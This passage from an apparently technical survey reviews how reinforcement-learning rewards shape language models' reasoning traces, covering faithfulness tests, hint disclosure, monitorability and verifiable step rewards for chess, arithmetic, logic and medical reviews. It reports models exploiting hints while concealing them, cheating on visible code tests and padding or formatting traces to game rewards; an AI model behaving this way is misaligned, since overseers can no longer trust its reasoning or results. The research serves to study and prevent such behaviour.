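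But a model can earn a high CIR simply by settling on its answer late in the trace. One puzzle is to find how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. In a printed trace, the model trained with the CIR reward fills two lists with three-digit numbers without showing where they come from, then answers 557. The answer may well depend on the trace, but the trace is nonsense, so rewarding causal use does not make the steps accurate.

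### Traces that contradict the answer

Outcome rewards can also damage consistency, as *Prioritizing the Best* found in models that reason about images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean consistency. A language model judged whether each trace's conclusion matched the final answer, and it agreed with two other judges on 89–94% of outputs.

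They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about counting and spatial relations. The reward was 0.1 for using the right format and 1 if the answer was also correct. Accuracy rose during training, while the share of outputs with a correct trace that matched the answer generally fell. This happened even on ordinary questions with no misleading text. (Repeated runs with different random seeds varied a great deal, sometimes more than runs with different training data.)

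These questions may not require much written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested five models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, and replaced their traces with a sentence containing no reasoning. Across 25 comparisons, accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +6.2 points. If a model can answer from the image without its trace, an outcome reward does little to keep its trace and answer in agreement.

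Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they added a caption or the opening of a trace to 40% of the spatial and counting questions, and made half of these additions misleading. The model became much better at ignoring false captions, but consistency still declined. In the second, they gave credit only when the answer was correct and the trace supported it, which preserved consistency.

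Combining the remedies failed. When a caption or opening was correct, the model could earn the full reward by repeating it, since the trace and the answer would agree and both be right. The model learned to follow whatever text came with the question rather than check it against the image. A planted false opening makes the full reward harder to earn, because the model has to retract the opening before its trace can support the right answer.

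Zhao and colleagues found much higher consistency in closed models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that the problem is not inherent in the task. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the judge did not have the companies' raw traces and probably read summaries or reasoning that the models wrote for the user.

### Influences the trace leaves out

A trace can also omit something that changed the answer. Testers look for this by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

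Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when hints swayed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training with an outcome reward improved disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

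Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier figure. The increase may be due to Young's more explicit hints, a judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, or a possible change in the hosted model. Across all 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, one scoring method counted 69.7% as disclosed and another counted 82.6%. The models differ in so many ways that these results cannot isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

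The result also depends on whether a tester checks the trace or the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. In 55.4% of them, the words appeared in the trace but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither.

A trace that doesn't mention a hint may also be merely incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many traces for each question and counted how often at least one of them disclosed the hint. With 16 samples, the rate for one small model was close to 90% when the hint was a professor's opinion. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. The chance of at least one disclosure rises with the number of samples even if each trace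 rarely mentions the hint, so a high rate offers limited reassurance to someone who reads a single trace.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tracked during training whether a model's traces mentioned the hints it used. They gave a small model arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. A model can therefore score 75% by copying the hint without doing any arithmetic, and GRPO with an outcome reward took the model to about that level. The model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its traces seldom mentioned them. Jia and colleagues then changed the hinted number, either in the prompt or where it appeared in the trace, and measured how far the answer moved. As training went on, changes to the prompt came to affect the answer more than changes to the trace.

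The model might have learned this habit from the hints in its training data, so Jia and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, adding wrong hints only during testing. GRPO did not make the model resistant to these hints, and as training went on, the model became less likely to disclose a hint it had followed.

They prevented this decline without changing the reward. In their most effective method, only the tokens of the trace contributed to the weight update, not those of the prompt or the answer. The model learned as much mathematics and followed wrong hints about as often as it did without the method, but its traces continued to reveal the hints. In a code-repair task, the model trained this way still cheated on the visible tests, but its trace now revealed the cheating.

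Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, give a more favourable account of outcome rewards. They trained two models that could already write long traces, and used another model to detect from the traces when a hint had affected the answer. Their score is the product of that model's success rates on affected and unaffected outputs, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Highest gain, steps 0–300 | Further change, steps 300–800 |
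|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The early column probably overstates the method's gain, because it reports the best result from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to show a gain even when nothing has changed. Still, the early rise followed by a plateau matches Anthropic's result. The difference from Jia and colleagues' second experiment may come from the starting models, since theirs had not learned to write long traces before GRPO.

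Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gains. Higher scores were correlated with less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt, which contains the hint, but not with stronger reliance on the trace. A model can therefore acknowledge a hint more often without depending more on the steps it writes.

### Habits that no reward protects

An intermediate representation follows conventions, such as its language, its layout and where the answer goes. Supervised fine-tuning teaches these conventions because every example follows them. An outcome reward reinforces them only if the scoring program checks for them or if outputs that follow them happen to score higher.

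Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe a model for English and eight Indian languages that quickly lost the convention of replying in the language of the request. After supervised fine-tuning, the model nearly always followed this convention. They then trained it with GRPO on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured data and office tasks, without rewarding it for using the right language. On a test of reading comprehension in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

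English outputs received 0.17 more reward on average, almost entirely because of the structured-data and office tasks. GRPO therefore pushed the model towards English in those tasks, and it began using English in other tasks too. The model may have kept most of its ability to read the texts, since its accuracy roughly doubled on the questions it still answered in the right script, although those may have been the easier questions.

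Outcome rewards can strengthen a formatting convention in the same way, which can look like better reasoning. The model's accuracy on 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8%, but its accuracy barely changed on problems where it put the answer in the required box. It had mainly learned to use the box more often, and Raj and colleagues calculate that this change alone reproduces 94% of the gain.

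A separate run from the same starting point added a reward for the requested language, a penalty for repetition and a set of instruction-following tasks in Indian languages. The reading-comprehension score, which had fallen from 36.5 to 17.2 in the original run, rose to 50.4. Because the new run combined these changes, the language reward may not account for the whole improvement. The model also learned to make only one tool call per turn, another unintended habit.

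### When the task needs written steps

Outcome rewards improve intermediate steps much more when a model cannot reach the answer without working it out in text. In Yu and colleagues' puzzles, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On such problems, a useful step makes a right answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the step.

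*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same principle to models that check other models' work. The reward depends only on whether the final verdict is right, but the models also get better at finding the first mistake. On records of agents using tools, this ability improved by 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points in two models that reason at length, and by 2.5 points in one that doesn't. The gains were larger on mathematics, where judging an answer usually means checking each line. An agent, by contrast, can fail by never taking a necessary action, which may leave no faulty line to find.

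Even when a task needs written steps, the steps that earn the reward can be false. Yu and colleagues print a MATH solution to illustrate the clearer traces that GRPO produced. The task is to find the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ −|*x*| + 3. In the trace, the model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), calculates half of 6 × 1.5, and answers 4.5. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). Its area is also 4.5, so the trace earns the full reward. The steps describe the wrong shape, even though a reader could recover the answer from them and the model may well have used them to get it.

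## Rewarding each step with a deterministic check

A program that recomputed the corners of the region would have caught the false triangle in that MATH solution, even though the area was right. Step rewards bring such checks into training. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a study of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B in which a judge assessed every step. An outcome reward alone would have reinforced the 18.2% of steps that were wrong in solutions with a right answer, and discouraged the 49.9% of steps that were correct in solutions with a wrong answer.

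### From a written claim to a reward

A step-checking pipeline first sets a format so that each claim appears in a predictable place. Models usually learn the format through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although some can follow one from instructions alone. A parser then extracts the claims using simple text patterns, and code compares each claim with a calculation, the rules of a game or a reference value. The training program adds a weighted average of the resulting scores to the answer reward. SFT tends to teach form before content, but this does less harm here because the pipeline mainly uses SFT to teach form.

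Suppose a checker scores the four earlier attempts at the candle problem on the two required steps, finding the number of hours and then multiplying. It gives 0.8 for calculating the hours correctly and 0.2 for multiplying correctly, even if the number of hours is wrong. The step score and the answer reward count equally.

| Written steps | Final answer | Step score | Answer reward | Total | Advantage |
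|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − 1 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | +1.45 |
| 1 − 5 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | +0.23 |
| 5 − 1 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 6 | 6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.38 |
| 5 + 1 = 6 hours; 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.30 |

The mean total is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.65. With the outcome reward alone, the two appearances of "5 − 1 = 4" cancelled out. Now they add up to +1.07, so training makes the correct subtraction more likely.

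The false subtraction "1 − 5 = 4" still has a positive advantage, although it is less than a quarter of the earlier +1. To make the advantage negative, the designer has to give the step score at least 1.43 times the weight of the answer. At double weight, the sign-error attempt gets an advantage of −0.22, but it also ranks below the attempt that ends in 6, so the designer has to accept that some wrong answers will score higher than some right ones.

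The result depends just as much on what the checker tests. A simpler checker might test only whether each equation is true and score each attempt by its share of true equations. "5 + 1 = 6" is true, so the attempt that adds the times would get a perfect step score. Its advantage would be −0.45, compared with −1.34 for the attempt that made one slip in multiplication, so training would penalise a misunderstanding of the problem less than a smaller error in arithmetic.

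### Claims about a chess position

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, built the full pipeline for chess and called it verifiable process supervision (VPS). The model reads a position and has to find the best move. Chess suits the method because some claims can be checked exactly against the rules, and a strong engine can supply reference values for the others.

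For SFT, a program converted analysis of 10,000 positions by the chess engine Stockfish into traces with a fixed layout. Each trace considers three candidate moves. For each move, it describes what the move captures or threatens, gives a likely continuation and estimates the chance of winning. It then picks the move with the highest estimate. GRPO training followed, using positions from 50,000 puzzles. The checker scored seven kinds of claim.

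| Claim | Full credit | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | Within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure | Falls to zero at 10 points |
| Advantage, measured in pawns | Within 0.1 pawns | Falls to zero at 3 pawns; zero if it favours the wrong side |
| Likely continuation | Next four moves match the engine's | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for each move up to the first mismatch |
| Capture | Right piece and square | Zero |
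| Check | Correct | Zero |
| Forced checkmate | Correct | Part credit if the number of moves is nearly right |
| Choice of move | Has the highest chance of winning among the moves analysed | Zero |

The last claim tests consistency, and the others test step accuracy. For the numerical claims, let *d* be the gap between the model's figure and the engine's, δ the largest gap that earns full credit and Δ the gap at which credit runs out. Between those limits, the score is

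$$r = 1 - \frac{d - \delta}{\Delta - \delta}$$

If a model estimates the chance of winning at 87% and the engine's estimate is 82%, the model is off by 5 percentage points and earns a reward of about 0.5. The tolerance allows for small fluctuations in the engine's estimates, and the slope gives more reward to closer estimates. The model earns nothing for a claim it leaves out.

The total reward adds the weighted claim scores to the rewards for format and for the answer:

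$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{7} w_k r_k$$

Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 and let the weights *w_k* change during training. For each kind of claim, the program keeps a running average μ_k of recent scores. The further this average is below 1, the more weight the claim receives:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp((1-\mu_k)/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp((1-\mu_j)/T)}$$

The temperature *T* controls how far apart the weights can move. A minimum of 0.05 keeps every claim in the reward, after which the program rescales the weights to add up to 1. All seven start at about 0.14. The model soon learned to describe checks correctly, and the weight for that claim reached the minimum within 20 training steps. The weight for the continuation rose to 0.24. (With the published temperature of 1, the largest weight could be at most 2.7 times the smallest, so this run probably used a lower one.)

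The changing weights did little better than fixed weights after SFT on 10,000 positions, but after SFT on a million positions, they reduced the average error in the chance of winning from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points. They also gave the most weight to a claim that the model could hardly learn, since the continuation score stayed below 0.05 throughout training.

The main comparison for Qwen3-8B used the 10,000-position SFT and changing weights.

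| Measure | SFT | SFT, then GRPO on answers | SFT, then VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move chosen | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in chance of winning | 31.0 points | 45.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Chosen move has the highest stated chance | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Captures described correctly | 39.9% | 21.5% | 61.5% |
| Continuation moves that match the engine's | 32.3% | 18.3% | 37.6% |
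| Different candidate moves analysed | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The SFT model learned the layout of an analysis but not how to evaluate positions. Its conclusion almost always agreed with its own figures, but they were off by 31 points on average. The training traces make this consistency easy to copy because they always end by naming the move with the highest number. Outcome-only GRPO more than doubled how often the model chose the best move, but made most of the trace worse. VPS chose the best move as often as outcome-only GRPO and improved on the SFT model in every row.

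Some of the damage from outcome-only training came from missing figures rather than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues count a missing figure for the chance of winning as an error of 100 points. After outcome-only GRPO, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had an average error of exactly 100 points, and its move never matched its stated figures. It had almost certainly stopped writing usable figures, as Raj and colleagues' model stopped using the requested language. With VPS, the Qwen3 model's error was 23.8 points and its consistency was 96.8%.

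Even so, the VPS traces are far from accurate. Their average error is about 22 points, more than twice the gap at which a claim stops earning any credit. Some of this error may come from omissions, but the figures in these traces can't be treated as reliable evaluations.

Kim and colleagues also tested causal use by altering traces and recording whether the model's move changed. When they altered the order of the stated chances of winning, the VPS model changed its move in 93.6% of positions and the outcome-only model in 41.5%. When they altered the move named in the trace's conclusion, the models changed their moves in 83.6% and 57.8% of positions, respectively. VPS rewarded causal use only indirectly, by rewarding the model for choosing the move with the highest figure, and the model evidently learned to follow the figures in its trace. These tests don't show how the model arrives at those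 figures, and it could choose a move first and then give it the highest chance of winning. Rewarding accurate figures makes this harder, but errors of 22 points are large enough that it could still happen.

SFT mattered most for the smallest model. Without it, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 never produced a correctly formatted output and so never got past the cold start. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 50.7% accuracy without SFT but wrote free-form text that the parser could not score.

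In a further experiment, GPT-4o-mini replaced the deterministic checks during training, scoring the traces for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. After training, GPT-4o rated the VPS traces 3.42 out of 5 overall and the judge-trained traces 2.25, while Gemini 3 Flash rated them 3.50 and 2.65. The judge-trained model often wrote in a rambling, self-questioning style, which GPT-4o-mini may have mistaken for careful reasoning. But clear presentation raises the ratings, so the VPS model's tidy layout probably accounts for some of its lead. The deterministic checks added only about 20 seconds to a training step of 610 seconds, because Stockfish had analysed the positions before training began.

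### Arithmetic as a cleaner test

The answer reward in the chess experiment came from a 270-million-parameter neural network trained to estimate the chance of winning after a given move, so the experiment did not test purely rule-based rewards. The network gives partial credit for good moves that are not the best, which helps training. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on GSM8K, where code can check both the answer and the arithmetic.

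| Training | Right answers | True equations | Answer matches the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| GRPO on answers, no SFT | 76.0% | 68.1% | 64.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO on answers | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| SFT, then equation checks | 75.3% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| SFT, then consistency checks | 75.2% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| SFT, then VPS with both checks | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

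Outcome-only training after SFT raised the share of right answers by 31 points, but it barely improved the arithmetic and reduced consistency by 20 points. Adding both checks did not reduce accuracy, and it raised the share of true equations from 65.8% to 90.5%. Results were similar for the base version of the model, which had no prior training in reasoning.

The consistency check improved the arithmetic almost as much as the equation check did. This makes sense if the answer reward stayed in place, as the accuracy suggests. An output would then earn full credit only if the answer was right and the trace led to it, and traces with false equations seldom lead to the right answer. This is encouraging for tasks where code can compare a trace's conclusion with the answer but cannot check the steps in between.

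The equation check has the same weakness as the simpler candle checker. It would pass "5 + 1 = 6 hours" and miss the wrong-quantity errors that Puduppully and colleagues found. It is also odd for a model to answer 76% of problems correctly when a third of its equations are false. The parser may have failed on some valid equations, and some of the gain may come from the model learning to write them more plainly.

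### Proofs in which every step must pass

In logic, a designer can check whether a step follows from earlier ones without a reference solution. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* uses such checks in a method called PRoSFI (Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates). The model first reasons in ordinary language, then summarises the argument as a list of formal steps. One problem gives the premises that Hattie has moral courage (h₃), that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles (h₄), and that Hattie gains respect if she stands up for her principles (h₁). The model must decide whether the statement "Hattie does not gain respect" is true. Its summary has two steps, shown here in words instead of formal notation.

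| Identifier | Depends on | Conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | h₃, h₄ | Hattie stands up for her principles | Universal instantiation and modus ponens |
| h_goal_false | h₁, s1 | It is false that Hattie does not gain respect | Modus ponens |

The program turns each row into a small theorem and uses a prover to check whether the conclusion follows from the listed dependencies alone. A step can have at most four dependencies, which stops the model from jumping to the answer by citing every premise at once. The last row's identifier serves as the model's answer, so the answer must be the conclusion of a step. In this dataset, the prompt supplies the premises in formal notation. When a model has to translate the premises itself, a statement can pass the prover and still misstate the source.

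The reward has four levels:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Right answer, at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, correct format | 0.1 |
| Wrong format or other failure | 0 |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles. They compared PRoSFI with an outcome reward and with a version in which the model had to write complete proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, judged whether the reasoning was sound. An output counted as sound only if its answer was also correct.

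| Reward | Hard: right answers | Hard: sound | Extra-hard: right answers | Extra-hard: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

(The paper's text describes both scores as falling when the model wrote complete Lean proofs, but its published figures show them rising on the hard set.)

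The large gap between right answers and sound reasoning under the outcome reward is probably largely due to the questions having only two possible answers, true and false, after the researchers removed the problems whose answer was "uncertain". An unsound argument can therefore reach the right answer by luck about half the time, and in Barzilai and colleagues' terms the ratio that favours a correct step over a false one is close to 1. Lucky answers are rarer on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the model has to identify every liar in a group. With eight characters, the outcome reward produced sound reasoning in 47.9% of outputs, compared with 80.9% for PRoSFI.

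Full Lean proofs were a poor basis for a step reward because a model of this size could rarely write them. Only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard set earned the full reward. Many of the proofs that compiled were a single general-purpose command that had little to do with the model's written reasoning. With PRoSFI, the model only has to state each conclusion, and the prover has to find the proof.

PRoSFI's lead over the outcome reward may overstate the effect of checking. Only the PRoSFI prompt included instructions to write small, explicit steps, so the format could have improved the reasoning by itself. Training with an outcome reward on the same format would separate the two effects. The prover also checks only the summary, so an output can earn the full reward with a false step in its ordinary-language reasoning. When the researchers read ten PRoSFI outputs, five contained an invalid deduction,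 two had minor errors and three were completely correct.

PRoSFI used no SFT. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already produce lists in this format when prompted, so 769 problems and a reward were enough. A separate SFT stage is therefore not always necessary, but it might have helped, since PRoSFI was not compared with a version that used SFT. The format also helps after training, because a program can check several answers to a problem and pick one whose steps all pass. The share of sound answers rose as the researchers sampled more answers per problem.

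### Reference labels for medical reviews

In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) applied step rewards to assessing the risk that flaws in a clinical trial biased its results. Medical reviewers make this assessment before combining results from several trials, and they usually treat it as a matter of expert judgment. Published guidelines break it into short questions with fixed answers. For randomisation, the model must state whether the trial reported its method, whether the method was truly random, whether anyone could have predicted the sequence, and whether the groups differed at the start. A decision tree then converts the answers into low, moderate or high risk; for example, a method that was not random means high risk.

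Their reward, which they call a verifiable process reward model, adds up two scores for every step *t* and one for the final label:

$$R = \sum_{t} \left( w^{\text{n}}_t s^{\text{n}}_t + w^{\text{l}}_t s^{\text{l}}_t \right) + r_{\text{label}}$$

Here *s*ⁿ measures whether the model's question at that point was right, *s*ˡ measures whether its answer was right, and the *w* terms are fixed weights. Despite the name, no learned model scores the outputs during training. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of trials.

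| Training | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| SFT on traces | 45.1% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| GRPO on the final label | 81.5% | 63.1% | 56.8% |
| GRPO on steps and final label | 87.9% | 65.2% | 60.7% |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding the final label, and the step rewards added between 2 and 6 points. Pronesti and colleagues drew their training data from CochraneForest and an extension of it, so the data may overlap with the first test. The smaller gains on the RoBBR sets are more reliable evidence.

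The reference answers are also less reliable than the term "verifiable" implies. Llama 3.1 405B wrote them when given the human reviewers' final judgment and asked for steps to justify it. The deterministic comparison therefore rewards agreement with another model's explanation of a known result. Two master's students checked 20 of these traces and found 96.7% of the step labels correct, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

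Pronesti and colleagues also ran two experiments on CochraneForest that each removed part of the reward. When they rewarded the order of the questions but not the answers, accuracy was 83.1%, so most of the gain from step rewards came from checking the answers. When they kept the step rewards but removed the reward for the final label, accuracy fell to 40.2%. This is surprising because correct answers to the questions determine the label. Either the model failed to learn the steps without the final reward, or it answered the questions well and then ignored the decision tree. Measuring consistency in this version would show which happened.

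They did measure consistency in the fully trained model, and 89.5% of its labels were the ones that its own steps implied. The best of three much larger models without this training managed 50.7%. They give no such figure for the models trained with SFT or with the outcome reward alone, so the step rewards may not deserve all the credit. (They also report that 75.0% of outputs were both correct and consistent, but with 87.9% correct and 89.5% consistent, at least 77.4% must have been both.)

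When learned judges scored the steps instead, accuracy was 78.2% with one judge and 76.8% with another. Rewarding only the final label gave 81.5%, so the judges' noisy scores lowered accuracy on this task, although the paper's text describes the judges as an improvement over outcome-only training.

Pronesti and colleagues also prove that their reward pushes the model in the right direction on average. Let *p* be the share of outputs with fully correct reasoning, μ_c and μ_i the average rewards of correct and incorrect outputs, and σ the standard deviation of all rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct output is

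$$\frac{(1-p)(\mu_c - \mu_i)}{\sigma}$$

which is positive whenever correct outputs earn more on average. The proof does not protect against every flawed output. In the candle group, the three attempts with a false or misguided step have an average advantage of −0.48, but the one with the sign error still gets +0.23.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

VPS and the medical reward give partial credit for each correct claim, whereas PRoSFI gives its full reward only when every step passes. Partial credit is a much denser signal. Suppose a trace has ten steps, each independently correct with probability 0.7. All ten are correct only 2.8% of the time, and a group of eight outputs contains at least one fully correct trace about 20% of the time. But the number of correct steps differs between outputs in nearly every group.

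Partial credit penalizes a broken step only lightly. If ten steps share the credit equally, a trace with one false step keeps 90% of its step score, and the penalty shrinks as the trace gets longer. The SFT loss dilutes decisive tokens in the same way. PRoSFI's levels are much stricter. On the four candle attempts, they would give rewards of 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and advantages of +1.69, −0.20, −0.74 and −0.74, so training would discourage the false subtraction.

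This strictness works only if some output in the group passes every check. If none does, and all are in the correct format, the only rewards are 0.3 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. The advantages are then the same as under an outcome reward, so PRoSFI provides no training signal about steps on problems where the model cannot yet write a sound proof.

The better kind of reward depends on how the claims relate to one another. In a proof, one invalid step can undermine everything that depends on it. But in a chess analysis, a poor estimate for one move does not make the description of a capture false, so discarding credit for the capture would be wasteful.

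Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, score the individual steps of a formal proof. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them contain errors. If the whole proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error receive one score, *d*₁, and all those from the error onwards receive another, *d*₂, even if Lean found nothing wrong with some of them. Kim and Yun reason that anything written after an error builds on an invalid proof, so their method gives a failed proof credit only for the tactics before its first error.

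The method also gets a signal from groups in which every proof fails. The step part of the advantage is the tactic's score minus the group's average outcome reward. If every proof fails, that average is zero, so the sound tactics get *d*₁ and the rest get *d*₂. The method adds the step part only to the first token of each tactic, while the ordinary outcome advantage applies to the whole proof.

A complete proof is correct only if every tactic is, so an outcome reward here is already all-or-nothing. Kim and Yun report that adding the tactic scores worked better than the outcome reward alone in most settings, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches. The overall gains were modest. With 64 attempts per theorem, their training raised a model called STP-Lean from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and left it at about 19% on ProofNet, which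 is based on university mathematics. Lean also rejects any proof with a false step, so these scores provide little evidence of how well partial credit works when a false step can go unpunished.

*Stop Summation* (2025) notes that researchers who use learned step scores often rate a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. This is similar to an all-or-nothing reward because good steps can't average out a bad one, but solutions can still differ in how bad their worst step is.

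### Which tokens receive the score

VPS and PRoSFI apply the combined reward to the whole output, so a false claim about one chess move also lowers the probability of the correct claims around it. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies each score to the part of the output it evaluates. The model reads a set of premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It writes one argument for the statement and one against it, each with a Lean proof, and a third explaining why the premises may not settle the question. Each argument gets its own advantage, based on whether it reached the right verdict, whether it agrees with the final answer and, for the two with proofs, whether Lean accepted the proof. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on six sets of logic problems.

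| Where the scores for each argument went | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (answer and format reward only) | 92.7% |
| To the argument that earned them | 93.7% |
| To the whole output | 90.8% |
| To a random stretch of the same length | 86.9% |
| To the opposite argument, for true and false | 72.8% |

Assigning the scores to the wrong argument hurt performance badly, which confirms that the model's learning depends on which argument receives them. The benefit of assigning them to the right argument is much less certain. Training with completely random rewards also raised accuracy, from 90.0% to 91.9%, so a one-point gain over ordinary GRPO could easily be an accident of training. Chen and colleagues measured only the answers, so the arguments may have improved by more or less than one point.

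Any reward for individual steps can also lead a model to write easy ones. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) used a learned checker to reward each sentence that the source text supported, and the model began to write sentences that were correct but added no information. The same can happen with a deterministic check. If the step score is the share of correct steps, a trace with one true and one false step scores 0.5, and adding eight trivial truths raises it to 0.9. The medical reward avoids this by fixing the list of questions, and PRoSFI gives nothing extra for more steps. VPS fixes the kinds of claim but not the number of moves to analyse. One of its models went from 2.6 different candidate moves per position after SFT to 4.9 after VPS, which could reflect either thoroughness or padding.

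Step rewards do not always work, even when the checks are simple. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many designs, including rule-based matching of intermediate values and separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer. None gave the models a useful signal, across three model sizes and two datasets. The researchers found that a plausible reward for linear algebra looked quite different from one for logical inference, and gave up on step rewards because they wanted a general method. Successful designs in other work are just as task-specific, since each relies on something that already defines a correct step, such as a chess engine's analysis, a medical guideline or a set of formal premises.

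## Rewarding whole structures: comparison, compilation and execution

Some intermediate representations, such as database queries, diagrams and formal theorems, have no separate steps to check, and a single missing condition can make the whole structure wrong. Code can score the structure by comparing it with a reference, passing it to a parser or compiler, or running it. When a program computes the final answer from the structure, as in *Logic-LM*, the remaining question is whether the structure means the same as the source text. The three checks provide very different amounts of evidence about this.

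### One query under three checks

Suppose a shop's database lists each customer's name, city and date of last order, and someone asks which customers in Paris have ordered since the start of 2026. The four parts of the reference query return names, read the customer table, require the city to be Paris, and require the last order to be on or after 1 January 2026. So far, every customer in the table lives in Paris.

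A common way to compare two such objects is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of parts they share by the number of different parts that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|S_{\text{reference}} \cap S_{\text{output}}|}{|S_{\text{reference}} \cup S_{\text{output}}|}$$

| Model's query | Overlap with the reference | Parser | Rows returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for orders after 31 December 2025 | 3/5 = 0.60 | Accepts | Correct |
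| Leaves out "city = Paris" | 3/4 = 0.75 | Accepts | Correct |
| Requires "city = London" | 3/5 = 0.60 | Accepts | None |
| Misspells a keyword | 0 (unreadable) | Rejects | None |

The first query means the same as the reference, but it scores lower than the query with a missing condition and no higher than the one about London. Comparison shows only that an object resembles one particular answer, so it works best when there is one natural way to write it. The parser checks whether a query is well formed, and three of these four are.

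Running the query shows only that it gives the right result on the available data. The query without the city condition passes because the omission doesn't change the result for any stored row. Under GRPO with an execution reward, it would get the same advantage as the correct query, much as the candle solution with the sign error did under an answer reward. Adding one customer from Lyon with a recent order would make the two queries return different results.

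Designers can choose other measures of distance. For nested objects such as programs or rule trees, they can use the tree edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. For a diagram or a graph of the objects in a scene, they can count the connections that the two graphs share. These measures all have the weakness in the table, because they treat a harmless difference in wording as the same kind of edit as a serious mistake.

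### Building rules and room diagrams

In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) used a reference-based reward to train Mistral 7B to turn Singapore's building regulations into code skeletons. A skeleton gives the names, parameters and nesting of a program's classes and functions but leaves the function bodies empty for programmers to fill in. They had 664 regulations with reference skeletons for training and 68 for testing.

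The main reward was the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of signatures. A signature combines a class or function's name, its parameters and its place in the hierarchy. The model lost 1 point for invalid Python and 3 points for an output that was both very short and far from the reference in length. Tree edit distance was only the test measure. The table shows its average for several starting points, and lower values mean the output is closer to the reference.

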